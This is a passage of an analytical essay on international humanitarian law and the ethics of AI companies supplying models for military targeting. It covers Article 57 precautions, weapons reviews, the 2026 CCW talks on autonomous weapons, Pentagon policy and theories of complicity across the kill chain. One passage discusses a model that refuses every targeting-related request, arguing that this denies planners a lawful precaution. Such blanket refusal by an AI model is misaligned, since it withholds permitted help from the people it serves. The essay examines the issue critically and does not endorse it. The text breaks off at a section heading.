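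Article 57 sets out what an attacker must do to follow these rules. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. The attacking side must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. It must also warn civilians if an attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account, so a commander with ten minutes to decide need not check as much as one with a month.

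The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so its rules bind American forces only as customary law. Customary law is unwritten and develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as customary law but disputes some details. Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. The United States told the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 1991 that this requirement was not customary law, which helps explain why it later declined to endorse NATO's wording on the same point.

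Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian building has no military use if they are in doubt. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated in 2015 that customary law contained no such presumption. A July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Geneva Conventions themselves bind the United States as treaties, and they protect civilian hospitals.

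### Duties before the weapon is released

The words "plan or decide" bring staff work within the law, although states have disagreed about how far down the ranks the duties go. Switzerland once declared that these duties fell only on commanders at battalion or group level and above, but withdrew the declaration in 2005. Britain interprets the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as falling on people who have the authority and practical possibility to do so.

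The rules give people the following work at each stage.

| Stage | Distinction | Proportionality | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and fusion | Gather facts about what a place or person is | Gather facts about civilians nearby | Take constant care to spare civilians |
| Nomination | Judge whether the target is a military objective | Record the likely harm and the advantage | Begin verification and record doubts |
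| Approval | Confirm the target's status, applying any presumption | Weigh the harm against the advantage | Choose the weapon, time and warning, or refuse the attack |
| Engagement | Watch for signs that the status has changed | Watch for harm that planners did not expect | Cancel or suspend if necessary |
| Combat assessment | Check the status again before another strike | Weigh a second strike afresh | Correct the information that planners will use next |

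An analyst who translates a telephone call is probably not planning an attack. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" in all military operations, a wider term than "attack", so the law still covers intelligence collection. An analyst who compiles the target folder is much closer to planning, and a commander who relies on the folder is using it to meet their own duty to verify the target.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how an error at nomination can affect legal responsibility. American forces bombed the embassy, believing it was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target and given the wrong address for the procurement agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav tribunal concluded in 2000 that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate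 to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them false information.

The same committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. The duty therefore starts when intelligence is collected, but a failure at that stage may leave nobody criminally liable. If a general model had supplied the wrong address, the committee's reasoning might excuse the crew and the commander in the same way, unless they had reason to distrust the model.

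Article 57 does not forbid planners to use software, but they must still do everything feasible to verify the target. Accepting a ranked list unread would fall short of that whenever there was time to check it. The word "feasible" also gives planners a reason to use a model. If they have one that could find, in a minute, a local news item about a clinic that opened last month, searching for such items is practicable, and a lawyer could argue that the law requires it. A model that refused every request connected with a target would deprive the planners of this precaution.

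### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not bind the United States, but the Pentagon's own policy has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. A review takes place before a system reaches the field, so reviewers could find that the system often mistakes irrigation pipe for missiles before that mistake gets into a target folder.

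Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review weapons covers decision-support systems. On the narrow view, a weapon injures or damages, and a ranked list harms nobody until a person acts on it. The wider view relies on the words "means or method", since an army that chooses its targets through software has changed how it fights, even if its bombs are the same. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, has argued that states should review decision-support systems for this reason. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and treats the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets.

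The narrow view fits the ordinary meaning of "weapon", but it has the odd result that lawyers would review the bomb that hits the warehouse and not the software that led analysts to think the warehouse held missiles. The wider view is hard to apply to general models, because the same model also does office work such as drafting leave requests. It makes more sense to review the whole targeting application, including its instructions, data and connections, than to review GPT or Claude alone. Lawyers would have to repeat that review when the application's language model changes, as Maven's did in 2026, because a new model can behave differently with the same data.

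### Human control at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. A British campaign group called Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Many governments adopted it, partly because they could do so without agreeing on what it meant.

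The ICRC, which promotes respect for IHL, narrowed the focus of the talks to two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. In its 2016 working definition, selecting a target could include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. Those tasks belong to collection and fusion or to nomination, but they make a system an autonomous weapon only if it then attacks without human intervention. A model that proposes a target to an officer is therefore outside the definition. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* takes the same approach.

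On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a new working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines its wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be functionally integrated with it, but the two might still be "operating together".

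The change could matter for general models. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the component that identifies a target may differ from one strike to the next. Sari argues that the definition, read literally, may cover a component just because it can contribute to an autonomous attack, and that such components might then need review under Article 36. The group's chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old, so it is unclear whether states intended the definition to cover a language model that sorts intercepts for a network that includes an autonomous weapon.

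The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, also explained when a person's choice of targets takes a system outside the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If people choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is still autonomous. The officer who sends drones against any missile launcher in a valley until dawn has chosen only a category, so by the chair's explanation the drones would be autonomous weapons. OpenAI's principles might still treat the officer's decision as sufficient human judgement.

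States found it harder to agree on what control people should have. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It suggested limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and said that a human should assess the legal obligations. It also called on states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Most of these limits concern what people decide before they activate the weapon, so they apply at approval more than at the moment of release.

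According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the American delegation rejected the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September, delegates were referring to "control and human judgement". In that word order, "human" may describe only the judgement. Turkey, which is not a party to Protocol I, stated for the record that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase.

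There was also disagreement about which weapons the text should permit. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but objected to two omissions. The ICRC wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which they would not create a significant risk of violations. Such a weapon might attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Under the second rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a missile launcher but not the warehouse near the clinic, whatever contents the target folder listed.

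Governments disagreed about what to do with the September text. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control.

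The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers were able to block one because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Any treaty is therefore at least some years away, and it might not cover a model that advises an officer.

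### Tracking, tracing and the targeting cycle

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control to be meaningful. They adapted the conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

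Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. One way to test this is to ask whether the system's output would change as its commander would want if the warehouse held irrigation pipe, or if patients were queuing outside the clinic. The system includes the people and procedures around the software, so tracking can fail as early as collection and fusion, for example if a model's summary turns "possibly missiles" into "missiles" and nobody downstream sees the original report.

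Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the history of the system's design and use must understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its effects. An officer who approves a target list without knowing how the model compiled it does not meet this condition, whatever is written on the form. The person who meets it could be someone away from the point of release, such as a commander, a planner or an engineer at the company that made the model. This makes the account unusually relevant to developers, but it also makes the condition fairly easy to satisfy on paper, because an engineer may understand the model very well and know nothing about the target.

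Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, draws on military practice in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) to argue that human control is spread over the whole targeting process. A pilot may release a guided bomb at coordinates that others developed, validated and approved, without being able to judge what is inside the building there. If meaningful control had to come from the pilot, much conventional bombing would already lack it. On this account, people make most of the important decisions when they nominate and approve targets.

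Ekelhof's description of distributed control fits both the joint targeting cycle and Article 57, which puts duties on several people instead of one. Distributed control protects civilians only if people at different stages can find one another's errors, and its weakness is that everyone can assume somebody else has checked. This risk grows when one model works at several stages. If it summarises the intercepts, drafts the target folder and compares the strike plan with the rules, three people may each sign a document containing the same mistake.

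The ICRC's critical functions focus on engagement, Ekelhof's account focuses on the planning before it, and tracking and tracing apply to the whole chain. None of the three implies that a person must do every task, and a model could help with nomination under all of them. They differ mainly in where an investigator would look for a failure after a bad strike.

### The American standard

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy uses this wording and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual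 control of the weapon.

The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before it enters service. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may identify potential targets, point them out to the operator and prioritize the selected ones. Those functions resemble nomination, and a system that performs only them does not need the senior review. The directive's strictest procedure therefore applies to autonomy in engaging targets.

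The directive bans no particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters when the 2023 version came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon has sometimes described it as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that engage targets without further human intervention. The same statement places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software, which is consistent with IHL.

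In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that to keep up with AI's capabilities. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that the update should tighten the definitions, because people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

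The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public statement of the American standard. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. A revision would also affect AI companies, since OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

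### Companies and war crimes

Courts have convicted suppliers who knowingly helped others commit war crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher to death for supplying poison gas to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill prisoners. Dutch courts later convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, and its statute requires someone who aids a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Other courts have required only knowledge, and some countries can prosecute the company itself.

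Supplying an AI model for lawful targeting is very different from the conduct in these cases, even if one of the strikes turns out to be a mistake. The legal risk rises if the company's executives learn that a customer is using the model to select civilians for attack and they keep supplying it. This gives a company a legal reason to stop helping with known crimes at any stage. It also gives the company an incentive not to monitor use, because its knowledge is harder to prove if it cannot see how its model is used on a classified network.

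The law gives the developer no comparable instruction for lawful work. The expert group's December 2025 draft states the traditional position that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The planner who asks a model to rank twelve sites must verify the chosen target whether the model produces the ranking or refuses. If the planner fails to verify it, a court can examine the planner's conduct and perhaps the commander's, but IHL has no rule on whether the developer should have trained the model to refuse.

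## How does moral responsibility change along the chain?

IHL applies equally to an aggressor and its victim, and it gives developers little guidance on what to refuse. Moral philosophers address two questions that the law leaves out: whether it matters which side the developer helps, and how much blame a helper bears for what other people do.

Just war theory is meant as a middle path between pacifism and the view that morality has no place in war. According to *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional conditions for going to war include a just cause, such as defence against attack, a reasonable prospect of success, and the lack of any less harmful alternative. The conditions for fighting justly closely resemble the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Philosophers also argue about liability. People are liable to attack if killing them would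 not wrong them, usually because they have lost their right to life.

### Does the justice of the war matter?

The political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the most influential modern account of just war, held that soldiers on both sides have an "equal right to kill". In his view, soldiers lose their immunity from attack by becoming dangerous to others, whether they are defending or invading. He held leaders responsible for the decision to go to war and soldiers only for how they fight.

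Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). His main reasons appear in an earlier lecture, *On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2006). He argues that someone who fights off a murderer does not lose the right to life by becoming dangerous to the murderer, and neither do soldiers who resist an invasion. The invaders therefore kill innocent people even when they hit only military targets. McMahan also finds it hard to see how any means to an unjust end could be permissible. Other critics of Walzer add that civilian deaths can be proportionate only to something worth achieving, so no number of them could have been proportionate to Iraq's seizure of Kuwait's oil.

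Defenders of equality can reply that an army protects its country only if its members do their jobs promptly, without each first judging the war. Soldiers may have no time to reflect, and the evidence they need may be secret. This is a serious argument about soldiers, but it does much less to excuse a software company. The company may not see the secret evidence either, but it is outside the chain of command and can take months to decide whether to sell. Sam Altman treated OpenAI's employees rather like Walzer's soldiers when he told them they could hold opinions about Iran and Venezuela but did not get to weigh in.

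If McMahan is right, a rule about which stages a model may help with cannot replace a judgement about whether the war is just. Suppose the missile store near the clinic belongs to a country resisting an invasion, and the invader's analysts ask a model to translate the call about the crates. The translation serves the unjust end just as the bomb does. A developer whose model translates the call but refuses to help release the bomb has still contributed to the wrong. If the missiles belong to the invader, helping the defenders nominate the store as a target may be the right thing to do.

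That judgement is difficult to make in time because a supplier usually signs a contract before anyone knows which wars its product will be used in. Within eight months of Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, American forces had raided Venezuela and gone to war with Iran, and a reasonable person could approve of one and not the other. McMahan (2007), in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*, argues that when soldiers are uncertain, refusing to fight is less morally risky than fighting. The risks are more evenly balanced for a supplier, since withholding a good model from a country under attack may also lead to innocent deaths.

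When signing or renewing a contract, a developer can judge the customer by the wars it has fought and by who can restrain it. Limits on which stages of the kill chain the model may assist with then offer protection if that judgement is wrong, and they may also prevent some wrongful strikes in just wars.

### Helping someone else do wrong

Catholic theologians have studied the ethics of assisting wrongdoing for centuries. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant commits no mortal sin by holding the ladder while his master climbs to a woman's window to rape her, if the servant fears serious harm for refusing. Flannery's *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (2021) describes how the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori took a distinction between formal and material cooperation from earlier writers.

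Formal cooperation means helping with a wrong while intending it, and it is always immoral. Material cooperation means helping without intending the wrong. It may be permissible, depending partly on how close the help is to the act. Indirect help also needs a proportionate reason, meaning that the good it achieves or the evil it avoids is important enough to justify it. The National Catholic Bioethics Center, or NCBC (2013), classes a pharmacy technician's taking an abortion pill to a patient's room as proximate cooperation. A janitor who cleans a laboratory where he knows that in vitro fertilization takes place cooperates only remotely. Readers who see nothing wrong with either procedure can still use the distinction between proximate and remote cooperation.

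In these terms, a company that supplied a model so that its customer could bomb clinics would be cooperating formally. If it instead supplies the model for lawful war, and the model helps put a warehouse full of irrigation pipe on a target list, the company cooperates materially. Its cooperation is more remote if the model translates a call than if it sends the order to fire. The NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil* also requires the helper to know that the help will specifically contribute to the wrongdoer's act, so a translation that may sit unread in a database would probably not count as cooperation.

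The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz puts much less weight on distance. No single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm that Allied bombers caused in Dresden in 1945. Kutz (2000) points out in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* that if people answer only for the difference they make individually, nobody answers for such harms. He proposes instead the Complicity Principle, quoted in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018): "I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally participate" in their wrong. Under this principle, participants are accountable whether or not their part changes the outcome.

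Two of Kutz's examples are close to the case of an AI company. An engineer designs control modules for a large firm and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer products. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Kutz holds the engineer accountable and rejects Miriam's defence that she only works in the lab, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves into seeing their lab work as separate from the weapon. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of her institution.

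On either view, the stage matters little. A company whose engineers work beside officers to improve a targeting system is taking part in a joint project, even if its model only writes summaries. Kutz uses a separate term, facilitation, for aiding a wrong without intentionally promoting it. That term would fit a firm whose public model an officer used through an ordinary account.

Kutz's principle is better at identifying who is involved than at measuring how deeply. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) gives a more detailed way to judge this. It argues that anyone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit, even without joining in it or sharing its purpose. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for helping, how much their help contributes, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

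Lepora and Goodin argue that the helper can be blamed for complicity only if they act voluntarily and know, or should have known, both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. They call this blame *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the act but something else may outweigh it.

A developer is complicit only if the strike it helps with is wrong, so it is not complicit if the war is just, the missiles are real and the clinic is safe. In an unjust war, McMahan would count even a perfectly accurate strike on the missiles as wrong, and the developer would have contributed to thousands of such strikes.

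### Scoring the four stages

If the warehouse holds irrigation pipe and the bomb kills the people working there, the officers who chose and carried out the strike are the principals, and the model's developer is a contributor. People at the company decided what to train the model for and whom to supply, and officers decided to rely on it. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of their book, notes that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for it. So even if the model were also a responsible agent, the officers and the people at the company would be no less responsible.

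Centrality needs the most explanation. Lepora and Goodin consider all the ways in which a wrong might come about, weighted by probability, and ask in what share of them the contribution is necessary. If *p*(N) is the total probability of the wrong and *p*(M) is the probability of the cases in which it could not happen without the contribution, then

centrality = *p*(M) / *p*(N).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the air force will bomb the warehouse. Seven of those ten percentage points depend on the model ranking the warehouse highly. In the other three, analysts would have nominated it anyway. The centrality of the ranking is therefore 7/10, or 0.7. Suppose the model also sends the order, but an officer could have sent it by radio in all but half a percentage point. The centrality of sending it is 0.5/10, or 0.05. These numbers are invented, but a large gap is plausible, because others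 might not have ranked the warehouse highly, whereas many channels can carry an order.

Proximity means the contribution's place in the causal chain. Help is less certain to lead to the wrong when more choices and chance events are still to come. What follows from an irreversible contribution can no longer be prevented. Planning role means whether someone helps make the plan or only follows it. The table scores one typical task at each stage.

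| Factor | Fusion: translating the call | Nomination: ranking the sites | Approval: checking the strike plan | Engagement: sending the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Low, since most calls lead to no strike | High | Medium, since lawyers check too | Low |
| Proximity | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Irreversibility | Low | Medium, since targets tend to stay on lists | Medium, since the commander can still cancel | High |
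| Planning role | Slight | Large | Some | None |
| Developer's knowledge of the use | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Shared purpose | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The knowledge scores assume that the developer knows which functions its model performs but cannot see individual requests. It would know that a link to a firing unit is meant to carry attack orders, but not that a particular attack was a mistake. Shared purpose is low at every stage because nobody in this case wants to kill the workers. It would rise at every stage if the developer endorsed an unjust campaign. The developer's freedom to act is also the same at every stage, unless the government compels it to help with a particular task.

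Lepora and Goodin also count how often someone contributes, which raises the score for fusion. A model that translates 100,000 calls may contribute little through each call but still considerably affect who ends up in the target files.

### Nearest to the death, or most decisive?

Centrality is highest for the ranking and proximity for sending the order. Similarly, in the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the aircrew was closest to the deaths, but the CIA had already determined which building would be hit when it nominated the target and gave the wrong location.

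The example leaves out the checks that follow nomination, which may make nomination look more decisive than it is. Validation, damage estimates and the commander's decision all come between the ranking and the bomb, and any of them could save the workers. Lepora and Goodin reduce a contributor's responsibility for this reason. The reduction should be smaller if the checks are not independent, as when the lawyer and the commander both rely on a target folder that the model wrote.

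Nomination may affect who dies without changing how many people die. If the air force has enough aircraft to hit 300 sites, taking the warehouse off the list moves another site into the top 300. That site might be a real missile store or another mistaken target. A refusal at engagement could save more lives if it stopped the strike, but it is unlikely to stop it when the model only passes on a message.

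The gap between how central a contribution is and how close it is to the strike also closes when the model does more. If the model picks the target and fires without a person intervening, its contribution is both central and close, because every version of the strike requires someone to release the weapon. The same is nearly true of a model that validates targets in place of an officer. Centrality depends largely on how much of the decision the model supplies, and a general model can supply much of it at the nomination stage while a person still formally decides.

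Some philosophers doubt that contributions can be ranked in this way. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio (2020) challenges an assumption that McMahan and others make about liability in war: that one person can be more of a cause than another. The centrality scores don't need that assumption, because they estimate the likelihood that the help will be necessary, which is a matter of degree.

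### If another supplier would step in

A developer may say that refusing is pointless because a rival will do the work. Events in 2026 support that prediction. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within months, and Emil Michael said users preferred some of the newer models.

A developer whose help changed nothing may be less to blame, depending on what complicity requires. Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that a person can be an accomplice without making any difference to the crime, because accomplices often help with crimes that would have happened anyway. The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees. He holds that accomplices do make a difference, through the actions of the people who commit the crime. On his view, a developer whose help changed nothing would have a better defence.

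Lepora and Goodin offer a middle position, using the example of a back-up assassin who is there in case the first assassin's gun jams. Her role is "potentially essential" even if the first shot kills, because people should judge an action by what they could have expected beforehand. By the same reasoning, a rival waiting to step in lowers the centrality of a developer's help but does not reduce it to zero. If it did, OpenAI, Google and xAI could each escape blame by pointing to the other two, even though all three were ready to help.

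The replacement argument is also weaker at nomination than it looks, because models that would relay an order identically may rank the same twelve sites differently. If a rival's model would have put the warehouse ninth, below the cut line, the first developer affected who died, even though the Pentagon could have found a replacement.

The argument has more force against a developer that refuses in order to save lives. *WARBENCH* found that models differ widely in how well they comply with the law of war, so civilians could be worse off if a careful developer left and a careless one took over. A developer might then be complicit and still be right to stay. But any supplier can claim that its replacement would be worse, so a developer that stays for this reason should be able to point to something it does better, such as having its model flag an out-of-date source.

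### Electricity, maps and general models

A developer can also point out that a general model is a general tool. An air force uses electricity, but hardly anyone blames the power company for a bombing. The National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* makes the same point about someone who delivers telephone books, which a reader may use to arrange an abortion. Lawyers call such help "neutral business assistance," a term Hajdin (2024) uses in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* for ordinary-looking trade that contributes to a crime, such as selling generic computer technology at market rates.

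Generality weakens two of the factors. A company that sells to everyone shares less of any one customer's purpose and knows less about what each customer does. But this effect has limits. The control modules in Kutz's example were also general, and the engineer still had reason to believe that some went into mines. A developer that signs a contract for classified military use and adapts its filters for it knows far more about its customer's business than the person delivering telephone books does.

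Being general-purpose does not make a model less central to an attack. Electricity powers the analyst's screen whichever building the analyst chooses, and a map shows all the buildings in the town, but a ranking picks out one warehouse. Comparing tasks is more useful than comparing products, since even a map can be decisive if it puts a building in the wrong place. The same model plays a background role, like electricity, when it drafts leave requests, but does a targeteer's work when it ranks sites for attack.

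In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011), McMahan argues that civilians who vote, pay taxes and keep the economy going contribute only negligibly to any killing, whereas many of the support crew on an aircraft carrier make an immediate and necessary contribution. Supplying a targeting model is more like the crew's work than like paying taxes. However, McMahan is asking whom soldiers may attack, and the bar for blame should be much lower. The bar for attack has to be high because as many as a quarter of the people in a modern industrial country may work in war-related industries, and very few civilians would be safe if small contributions cost them their right to life.

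The general-tool argument works best for a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. If an army then uses the model to rank targets, without a contract or help from the developer, the developer is in nearly the same position as the map seller. It has also given up most of its power to stop the army.

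## Should the limit sit at engagement?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all set some version of a rule for their Pentagon work that a model should not select and attack a target without a person making the decision. This limit is popular partly because people with different objections to autonomous weapons can support it. But some of those objections will no longer apply as models improve, and others apply well before anyone releases a weapon.

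### Reliability

Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons is that the technology isn't ready. In the same statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make models reliable enough for these weapons, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer implies that Anthropic doesn't object to them in principle. Amodei also wrote that the weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today", but that objection would lapse once someone built the guardrails. Anthropic's limit on domestic surveillance is different, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance worse.

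Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares these weapons with Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo spent years collecting road data, training on it and testing under human supervision, and its cars still work only in carefully mapped places. Nobody has done the same with general models on battlefields, so nobody can predict with much confidence where they would fail.

To judge how reliable autonomous weapons would need to be, *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) borrows the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. A system's tolerance level is the degree of reliability it must meet, given what it costs to build, what it is worth, how much harm its failures do and who suffers that harm. Bridges and drugs both have tolerance levels. If a malaria drug makes a patient hallucinate, regulators can't tell whether the drug is below standard without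 knowing how many people took it.

A weapon would need a lot of similar evidence. If a system makes no wrongful attacks in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, under conditions like those of the war where it would be used. They would probably have to repeat the trials when the developer released a new model.

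Some defenders of autonomous weapons think the standard should be lower. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine need only behave better than the average soldier, who may be exhausted, frightened or angry. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 US Army medical study from the Iraq war, in which soldiers admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and showed little understanding of what a war crime is. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) illustrates the argument with an example in which a soldier picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine 5%, which makes it hard to insist on using the soldier.

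That comparison leaves out how often each would attack. A cheap, quick machine will probably attack more often than a soldier, and with four times as many attacks it would hit as many wrong targets as the soldier did. The comparison also leaves out that the soldier could use the machine. If the software is good at recognising a civilian lorry, it can warn a person who is about to fire on one, so the machine alone should be compared with a person who has its help.

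Another philosopher, Bradley Strawser, defends a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to a needless risk of death. Strawser first used it in 2010 to argue for a duty to fly uncrewed aircraft, and it seems to extend to autonomous weapons. But a drone pilot in Nevada is already safe, so taking the decision away from the pilot protects nobody unless a person can't decide in time or the enemy has cut the link. The principle also applies only to good goals, so it gives an aggressor's commanders no reason to automate.

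### Responsibility

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes an imaginary case in which an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be a burden, but they don't justify it.

Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, which is the least that is owed to the enemy and to the relatives of the dead. The second premise is that nobody can fairly be blamed for what this aircraft did. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could choose wrong targets, and they could not predict or control what it learned from experience. The commander sent it into battle, but if it really chooses its own targets, the commander would be blamed for the aircraft's decision. Punishing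 the machine would be pointless, since it can't suffer in any way that matters to us. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do. Simpson and Müller think the comparison shows that the commander is still responsible. Joseph Kony, who leads the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. They argue that anyone who gives a dangerous task to an agent known to be unfit for it is negligent, even if the agent is partly independent.

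This is a good reply for general models. Researchers publish the models' error rates, so an officer who lets one choose targets knows, or ought to know, that it will sometimes choose badly. Because this unpredictability is well known, it is a reason to blame the officer for relying on the model.

A smaller gap remains. Simpson and Müller say that if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. A weapon that met a sensible standard could likewise kill a family without anyone being at fault. But they distinguish blame from responsibility. A drug company, for example, is responsible for the rare side effects of a product it knows can cause harm, even when it has done nothing wrong. A developer that sold a model for use in autonomous weapons would be responsible in much the same way. Conventional bombing also causes deaths that nobody is to blame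 for, so this gap isn't unique to autonomous weapons.

Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises also has a reason to worry about nomination, which supporters of an engagement limit might not want. Sparrow notes that a version of the problem arises when a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI to reach it. The example is a fighter pilot whose display marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot. The same doubt applies to a commander who approves the warehouse near the clinic because a model ranked it second out of twelve sites.

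### Judgement and reasons

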